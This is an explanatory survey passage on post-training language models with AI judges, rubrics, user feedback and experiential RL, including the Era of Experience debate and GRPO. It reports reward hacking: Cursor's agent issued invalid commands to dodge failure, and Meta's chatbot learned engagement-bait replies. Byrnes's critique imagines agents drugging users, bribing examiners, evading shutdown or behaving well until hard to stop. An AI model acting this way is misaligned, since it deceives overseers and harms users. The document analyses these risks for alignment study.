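The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, roughly 43% of all comparisons, and wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

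### AI labels at a tenth of the price

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model as the labeller. Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF with RLHF directly. A large PaLM 2 model chose between pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on its choices. Human evaluators then compared the results with a baseline that had only gone through SFT.

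| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Both kinds of training produced longer summaries, which evaluators may favour. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 59% and 61%, so training on AI labels still worked nearly as well as training on human ones.

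The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. The AI figure covers two queries per pair of responses. Models, especially small ones, may favour a response because of its position, so the researchers reversed the order for the second query and averaged the answers.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a language model judge that scored each response from 1 to 10 during RL. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This avoids a stale reward model, because the judge scores the latest responses directly. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was the same model that RL started from, yet evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

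People still supplied the tasks and told the AI judge what to look for. The instructions for judging summaries defined coherence, accuracy and coverage at length, much as a guide for human labellers would. Developers later used AI feedback to train reasoning models too, including DeepSeek-R1, for which a model judged preference pairs.

### A model that judges its own responses

Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the model it trained. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the explanations in the judging examples, and the researchers kept the examples whose scores matched human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt, scored them out of 5, and trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

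Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% without new human judging data. The average response also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement.

The gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third versions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier self-rewarding methods were weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

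The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of the judging instructions. Before it saw any judging examples, the model agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used the researchers' scale, which added a point for each quality, but on only 26.6% when it used a different five-point scale.

### Rubrics: a checklist for every question

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. One way to calculate the reward is

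$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria weighed 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a specified pitfall weighed 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind. A response that meets all but the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. With a single criterion, a match with the answer key, the formula becomes RLVR.

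A second version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, which worked better than fixed weights. The researchers used it to compare sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Model's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
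| AI rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human rubric | 34.8% |
| AI rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics matched human-written ones, but only when the AI writing them could see a reference answer. These answers came from experts or stronger models, so expert knowledge could still enter through them. Using the same list of general criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each one.

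These scores need some caution because, in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. A model that learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well on both. Scores also rose on multiple-choice science questions, which is harder to explain this way.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer, or build rubrics from web material. This material costs less than an expert's time, but people wrote much of it too.

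### Learning from the people who use the model

Users' reactions are a source of human judgement that grows as more people use the product. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a September 2025 proposal from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues examined over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of their messages, users repeated a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. The researchers had a model rewrite its response using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the new version. Their second method summarised each user's past preferences and used a reward model to choose responses that suited them.

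In a study with ten participants, the trained models' responses beat the original model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The first method depended heavily on a reward model to remove bad rewrites, gaining 23.4 points on one evaluation with this filtering and 2.5 without it. Ordinary conversation was too noisy to use by itself.

The rewriting method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public dataset contained suitable conversations, so the researchers simulated users who pointed out mathematical mistakes that PRM800K's labellers had already marked.

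Training on a simpler signal from a live product can reward unhelpful behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The version trained hardest to attract them received 28% more in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Excessive training produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned reactions but were of no use to the user.

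Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help select training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators for RL. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. But engagement is a commercial goal, and people may talk longer to a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its replies.

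In March 2026, the software company Cursor described training its coding agent on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is closer to a grounded reward, which is measured from the consequences of an action, than a judge's opinion is.

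Even so, the agent learned to exploit the reward. The developers had been discarding attempts with invalid commands, so the agent issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

Users' messages also need to be interpreted. *WildReward* (2026) uses a model to grade users' follow-up messages, with written rules for ambiguous cases. For example, "Okay, next question" counts as neutral unless the grader rates the response itself as very good or very bad.

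### Does AI feedback remove human judgement?

AI feedback clearly removes a lot of labour, but much of the human judgement remains in a compressed form.

| Method | What a model judged | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Which response is less harmful | Principles, helpfulness labels, many of the prompts |
| RLAIF | Which response is better | Tasks and judging instructions |
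| Self-rewarding models | The quality of its own responses | Example responses, rankings and a scoring scale |
| Rubric rewards | Whether a response meets the criteria | Design of the rubrics, some reference answers |
| User conversations | Which rewrites to keep | Requests and feedback |

The documents are short because the judge model has already learned so much from pretraining. A principle about what a wise and ethical person would say is useful only if the model has learned from human writing what those words mean. Pretraining text therefore supplies some of the information that labellers used to provide. Many judges are also trained further on human examples or preferences.

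The best evidence against this view is that the self-rewarding model became a better judge, as measured by agreement with human rankings, without new human judgements. The experiment shows that a model can get more out of a small amount of human judgement, but it doesn't show whether the model can judge well where people cannot.

Replacing human labels with AI feedback changes the kind of error in the data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias. If five labellers independently pick the more popular response 84% of the time, their majority vote picks the less popular one only about 3% of the time. Asking one AI judge five times does not help if it favours long responses every time. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies the judge's bias, and its effect on later training, as a central question for reinforcement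 learning from AI feedback.

Recent work has found ways to limit these biases. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of good and deliberately altered medical answers and found that rubrics improved accuracy at every model size, especially for small judges. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep their reward model from learning to favour these features.

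Another option is to save human labels for the cases where they matter most. Lambert describes systems that send difficult examples to people and the rest to a model. Lee and colleagues had instead pooled human and AI labels for summaries, and found no improvement over human labels alone. Whether mixing the two helps probably depends on which cases people judge.

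## "Welcome to the Era of Experience": the argument and its critics

Human labellers and AI judges usually score a response before anyone has acted on it. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that models should learn mainly from what happens afterwards. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is a preprint of a chapter for the book *Designing an Intelligence*. It contains no new experiments, so its case depends on reasoning and the results of earlier systems.

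### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument of Silver and Sutton runs roughly as follows:

1. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Imitating people reproduces many human abilities, but by itself it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. New theorems and inventions are not in the data.
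3. If people judge a model's actions in advance, the model can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate.
4. A strong model will outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data.
5. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the model does. A model can get such data by interacting with its environment, and in time this experience will far exceed human data in scale.

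Silver and Sutton hedge the claim about imitation, but they are more confident that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurement or source.

Silver and Sutton also present the change as a partial return to older methods. In the 2010s, RL agents mastered games and other simulated tasks with one clear reward. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. But these agents never progressed to open-ended problems with many unclear goals. Language models trained on human text could handle a huge variety of tasks, and researchers largely set the older approach aside. Silver and Sutton argue that this sacrificed an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. The aim now is to combine that ability with the broad range of language models.

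### What an experiential agent would be like

Most chatbots of early 2025 treated each conversation as a fresh start. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over one long stream of experience. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months and revise its advice as trends appeared. Such an agent could also accept worse short-term results for a later benefit, which a system has no reason to do if its only goal is to answer the current question.

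The agent would exchange text with a user and also act on the world and observe it directly. It might operate a computer through the same interface a person uses, or call other programs. A science agent could read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm. Coding agents that run the code they write and read the error messages already do some of this.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents whose rewards are grounded in the consequences of their actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is guessing how the cake will taste, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. A person who eats the cake and reports that it was good provides a grounded reward. Both judgements come from a human, but only the second is made after the result is known. This fits the paper's concession that experience and human data are not exact opposites.

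Finally, the agent would not have to reason as people do. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and suggest that an agent could find more efficient ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous numbers. It could also learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. The paper acknowledges that such reasoning may be harder for people to interpret.

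### The reward proposal, worked through

Grounded signals are easy to find. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists more than 20, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and likes. But a user's goal rarely matches any one of them. For example, an agent rewarded only for a user's step count would give bad advice to someone with an injured knee.

Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, because one optimisation takes place inside another. They explain it only in words, but a simple version would be

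$$\pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\sum_i w_i(g;\phi)\,x_{i,t}\right],\qquad \phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\ F(\pi_\phi)$$

Here g is the user's goal, x_{i,t} is the value of signal i at time t, w_i is the weight the reward network gives that signal, φ are the network's parameters, and F is the user's satisfaction. The left-hand formula describes the agent, which looks for the behaviour π that earns the most reward under the current weights. The right-hand formula describes the correction, a search for the parameters φ that lead to the behaviour that most satisfies the user.

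Suppose each signal has a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, and the agent is choosing between two plans. The network starts with weights of 0.2 for heart rate, 0.2 for sleep and 0.6 for steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
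| Shorter walks by day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

At first the agent recommends the late walks. After two weeks the user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes the weights to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The daytime walks now earn a higher reward. This one judgement by the user affects the reward for everything the agent learns afterwards. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of autonomous learning in this way.

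The proposal needs no human reasoning traces and far fewer preference judgements than RLHF. People still supply the goal and the feedback. They also supply part of the environment, since someone has to make the fitness tracker and decide that it should count steps. The reward network also has to interpret the request. For a request as vague as "improve my fitness", this requires knowledge of what people usually mean by it, which at present comes from pretraining text.

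### Is useful human data running out?

The forecast that developers will exhaust the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032 is based on all usable public text. Silver and Sutton make a narrower claim, about data that can improve a strong model. Another million explanations of how to add fractions would enlarge the stock but would not improve a model that never gets fractions wrong. Useful data could therefore run out in some subjects long before text does.

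However, AI developers are paying experts more each year, which suggests that newly commissioned human data still helps. The premise that human data is running out is more convincing for text that already exists than for everything people could still write or check. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because if imitating people limits how capable a model can become, even an unlimited supply of human text would not remove that limit.

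### Imitation alone, and imitation as a start

A model that imitates people can outperform all of them, so the idea that an imitator can't exceed its source is wrong if taken literally. Suppose ten people each answer the same 100 questions, and each gets a different ten wrong. A model that learns the most common answer will get all 100 right, although each person scored only 90. A model can also combine facts that no single person knows all of. But imitation can't provide information that nobody has recorded, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

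Silver and Sutton's wording allows for some of this. They write that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, which is plausible. A much stronger claim would be that any model that starts from human data remains limited by it, and the paper's own best example counts against that. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs, about 0.1% of the total, gave the system a start, but it went on to solve problems beyond them.

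A historical example in the paper has the same weakness. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. An agent trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. They conclude that an agent without contact with reality becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. But the scientists who replaced each of these views had first learned it from other people, and they made progress by testing what they had learned. This is a reason to add experience to human data, but it gives little reason to do without human data.

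Training a model on human data first could still do subtler harm by keeping its search close to familiar methods. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, which suggests the effect need not be strong. But AlphaProof is only one system, and mathematics is an unusually well-defined field.

### Judges, and signals that mislead

Checking a solution is usually easier than writing one, so a model trained on human judgements can become somewhat better than its judges. Human judgement is a more serious limit for ideas whose value becomes clear only later. If experts had scored AlphaZero's moves in advance, they might have marked down some strategies that players now copy.

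Measured signals also have limits, because an agent can only improve what someone measures. The paper lists likes among its grounded signals. The "Love" reactions that Han and colleagues used to train Meta's chatbot were real events too, but they were a poor guide to what users needed.

The line between human judgement and grounded reward is also less clear for RLVR than the paper's division into eras suggests. Some RLVR rewards depend on the consequences of running a program against a test suite, while others depend on whether an answer matches one that a person wrote down in advance. Silver and Sutton count training towards experts' answers as a human-data method, yet they cite DeepSeek-R1, which learned largely from questions with known answers, as a sign that the new era may have begun.

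### Why experience might also stop improving

A short calculation shows why a fixed set of problems wears out. If a model attempts each problem eight times and succeeds half the time, it will have both successes and failures to compare on 99% of the problems. When its success rate reaches 99%, that falls to about 8%:

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8=\begin{cases}0.992 & p=0.5\\ 0.077 & p=0.99\end{cases}$$

Experience also becomes less useful if the environment never gets harder. An agent that acts in one simulator with one list of tasks will eventually master them and learn little from new data. In chess, self-play solves this because the opponent improves along with the player. In most other fields, somebody has to provide harder tasks or richer environments. The conclusion that experience keeps improving therefore depends on an assumption about where new challenges come from, and in much of today's training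 they come from people.

Sutton argues that the world itself provides new things to learn. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page for a 2026 podcast, outlines what Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, call the "big world hypothesis". The hypothesis holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and always needs updating. If that is right, an agent in the real world will never run out of things to learn, though it may not get feedback on them quickly enough.

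### Byrnes's objection

The best-developed criticism of the paper is Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees with the paper's forecast that powerful future AI will probably consist of RL agents that learn from experience, but disagrees with its reward proposal. Silver and Sutton suggest that the proposal could make such agents steerable towards whatever users want, but Byrnes thinks it would produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only when it benefits the agents themselves.

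Part of the objection is about reward hacking, or earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes sleep, it could drug the user. A sufficiently capable agent might force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

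In the fitness example above, suppose the paint shaker earns 1.0 for steps, 0.9 for sleep and 0.5 for heart rate while the user lies in bed. The total is 0.81 under the corrected weights, more than either honest plan earns. The user would presumably notice and complain, and the network could reduce the weight on steps. But the agent would still look for the easiest way to raise the remaining signals.

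Byrnes argues that user feedback does not solve this because an agent can manipulate it like any other signal. An agent rewarded when people express happiness could pressure them into expressing it. Byrnes pictures the reward network as choosing weights for 100 signals, and calls the set of possible choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A better method of choosing the weights would not help if every combination leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

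Byrnes raises another problem, which even a well-designed reward would not solve. Many RL agents plan with a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function, and the estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Normally the agent receives the actual reward and corrects its estimate. If the agent planned to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward, the correction would come too late. Byrnes compares this to people who make sure they never take an addictive drug because they predict the result, even though their brains would reward them for taking it.

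Developers currently deal with such failures by watching an agent, switching it off when it misbehaves, and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a good while and make a lot of money, but to fail once an agent can plan around the developers' intervention, for instance by behaving well until it is hard to stop. In a comment under the post, Byrnes wrote that the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was probably a minor fault that ordinary debugging would fix. The warning is about later systems that rely much more on RL.

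The objection also includes an unusual argument that human data is a safeguard as well as a limit. Pretraining turns observations of human writing directly into behaviour, so a language model inherits many ordinary human tendencies, including kindness. On this view, an agent that learned only from reward would learn what people feel without acquiring any reason to care.

Byrnes's individual examples are convincing, and milder versions have already occurred, such as the deliberately invalid commands from Cursor's coding agent. The broader claim that every combination of signals is dangerous remains unproven, since Byrnes supports it only with examples and an invitation to propose a reward that can't be gamed. It also assumes an agent with long-term goals and broad freedom to act. A fitness assistant that can only send messages has far fewer ways to cheat, but Silver and Sutton want agents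 to have both.

In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects specification failures to become a major problem again because RL reward functions are written in code, not natural language. One possible reply is to have a language model judge the agent's behaviour against a plain description of what the user wants. This would weaken the contrast between code and natural language, but it would bring human priors back into the reward. Optimising hard against a learned judge can also make the results worse, as Gao and colleagues showed with reward models.

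### What the paper's safety arguments answer

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that research is needed to make the transition safe. They also give three reasons why learning from experience might improve safety.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learns from experience can adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, while a fixed system may keep behaving in ways that no longer suit the situation. The agent could also notice that it is causing distress and change course. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI system will do harm through ignorance of its surroundings. It does not answer Byrnes's objection, which concerns an agent that fully understands human distress but has no motive to prevent it.

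The reward can also change. Silver and Sutton use philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources. If the reward were correctable, the goal would change in response to signs of human concern long before that. This deals with mistakes that people notice in time and can still undo, which probably describes most reward hacking so far, but not with an agent that hides the problem or resists correction. Silver and Sutton say that misaligned rewards can "often" be corrected this way, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

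Their last argument is that physical experience takes time. Even a drug designed with AI has to go through trials, which may slow how quickly AI can improve itself. That would give people longer to find mistakes, but it would not change what the agent is trying to do. The delay is also shortest in mathematics and software, where a computer can generate and check attempts very quickly, as AlphaProof did to produce its 100 million proofs.

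### Related views about human knowledge

Sutton's distrust of human input goes back well before language models. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding into AI systems, which general methods then outperform. As The Decoder summarises it, the largest advances have come from machines that improve themselves using massive computing power and little built-in knowledge.

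Language models only partly follow this lesson. Their designers wrote in very few rules about grammar or facts and relied on computation, as the essay recommends, but the text they train on is itself an enormous store of human knowledge. Sutton has recently stressed this reliance on human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton regards language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence, and Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". In a lecture abstract published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Sutton says that AI has to some extent "lost its way" and needs agents that learn continually from first-person experience.

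Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, are also dissatisfied with fixed datasets but would keep human data as the foundation. They call a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but also become more predictable as the observer studies more of them. Random noise doesn't qualify because nobody can learn from it. A model trained on a fixed dataset can be learnable, but it eventually stops surprising an observer who has seen the kind of thing it produces. This definition is clearer than Silver and Sutton's account of what "data that improves" might mean. Hughes and colleagues propose building open-ended systems on top of models trained on human data, partly because those models capture some of what people find interesting.

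Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the case for human data more directly in *The Second Half* (2025). RL researchers had long focused on algorithms, and later on environments, and paid little attention to what an agent already knew. Yao argues that this prior knowledge mattered most, and that it came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with RL. An agent that can already read and reason can make sense of a new task without millions of random attempts. Yao still agrees with Silver and Sutton about long streams of experience. He criticises tests that treat every task as separate, because a human engineer gets better with each problem in the same codebase.

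These positions differ mainly over how an agent should begin learning. Yao would start with human text, as would Hughes and colleagues. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) allows this, since it describes learning "predominantly" from experience. Silver has since taken a stricter position on the use of human text.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge, from basic motor skills to major intellectual discoveries, through experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They say it might rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin are describing an ambition, and they stand to gain from it because they work for Sequoia,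 which has invested in the company.

In April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six people later named cofounders had worked at Google DeepMind, three of them with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, is working with Ineffable on infrastructure for large-scale RL. In September, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company was ten months old and had no product.

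The plan would completely remove two of the six human inputs, pretraining text and reasoning traces, but it would make others more important. Huang and Lin describe an agent learning in a world "built to teach it", and someone has to build that world and decide what it rewards. The plan also gives up the easiest way to make the 2025 reward proposal work, because without human text, an agent would have to discover language before it could understand a request to improve someone's fitness.

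In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab with Javed. Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. According to Sequoia Capital, the founders want the agent to have a trillion parameters.

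The lab shares its name with Sutton's Oak architecture, which the lecture abstract outlines. Every component learns continually, instead of stopping when training ends. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far the weight moves after an error. In principle, a weight that stores something reliable could change slowly while others adapt quickly. The system keeps forming new abstractions, so that it can plan in units larger than single actions. Repeated training tends to erase older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, but Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm.

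The two companies therefore disagree about where experience should come from. As Constantin describes Silver's plan, agents will learn by practising in simulated worlds, which is fast and safe. Sutton and Javed hold that no simulator comes close to the complexity of the real world. If they are right, Ineffable's agents may master their simulations and still have much to learn outside them. Oak Lab's agents would avoid that problem, but they could learn only as fast as real events unfold.

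## From STaR to DeepSeek-R1: rewarding only the final answer

Silver and Sutton cited DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the era of experience may have begun. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first had a base model attempt questions with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, without showing it any worked solutions. Earlier researchers had tried a simpler version, in which a model writes solutions and trains on the ones that reach the correct answer.

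### STaR: learning from solutions that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, looked for a way to teach a model step-by-step reasoning without thousands of human-written examples. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that had answers but no solutions. Each round of training had four steps:

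1. The model read the worked examples and wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. A program kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
3. When the model got a question wrong, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the model tried again.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, and used the result to start the next round.

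Without hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not yet solve, and it would eventually stop improving. If it failed Beth's cookie problem, the researchers could tell it that the answer was 6 and ask for reasoning that led there. They then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On two-digit addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%.

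The researchers also tested the method on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Method applied to GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers only, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, so STaR almost made up for the difference in size. STaR's result on GSM8K was much weaker in absolute terms. Even with hints, the model generated usable reasoning for only 28.7% of the training problems.

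A correct answer does not guarantee good reasoning, especially on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right 20% of the time. Some of the model's explanations just repeated the condition in the question and asserted that the chosen answer met it. Yet the 20 crowdworkers who ranked explanations were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how difficult it is to get good explanations from annotators, not that the model reasoned as well as a person.

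STaR also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The older and weaker GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic.

### ReST-EM: the same loop with larger models

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) applied a similar loop, called ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on those solutions. They also ran the loop on 2,342 introductory programming problems, with test cases instead of an answer key.

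ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by about 6 percentage points, more than fine-tuning on the human-written solutions did. That comparison favoured ReST-EM because it had several solutions to each problem, while the human dataset had one. The researchers then compared training on one human solution per question with training on one model solution per question, using about 5,000 questions, and the model's solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own, which would also help explain what Du and colleagues later found with 50 competition problems.

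Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints. In early tests, hints had greatly increased the number of solutions that reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning, since a model that already has the answer can write steps that do not lead to it.

Further rounds soon brought little or no improvement. Accuracy on MATH rose only from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. On the programming problems it fell in the second round, probably because the model had begun to overfit to such a small set. People had supplied all the problems, answers and tests, and Singh and colleagues note that each new kind of task would need its own set.

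### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same question

STaR and ReST-EM discard failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can also use them by making them less likely. This requires estimating how much better or worse each attempt was than expected, a quantity called the advantage.

The usual algorithm in RLHF, PPO, estimates the expected reward with an extra network called a value model. This network is often about as large as the language model itself. It also has to predict the outcome from an unfinished response, which is difficult if the model may go on to revise what it has written. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation:

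$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and is right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

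| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | None to reward | None to penalise |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that drops such questions.

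The advantages enter the quantity that training maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The question is q and attempt i is o_i. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of the attempt under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The two versions differ because developers generate attempts in bulk and then update the weights several times. The clip function limits how much one attempt can change the model. Once a correct attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it more likely brings no further benefit. The last term, weighted by β, is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

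Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in the common form of GRPO. First, GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This can make wrong answers grow longer. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. This multiplies the update by about 4 when 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, but only by 2 when 8 do. When the researchers removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped growing longer and accuracy did not fall.

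### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

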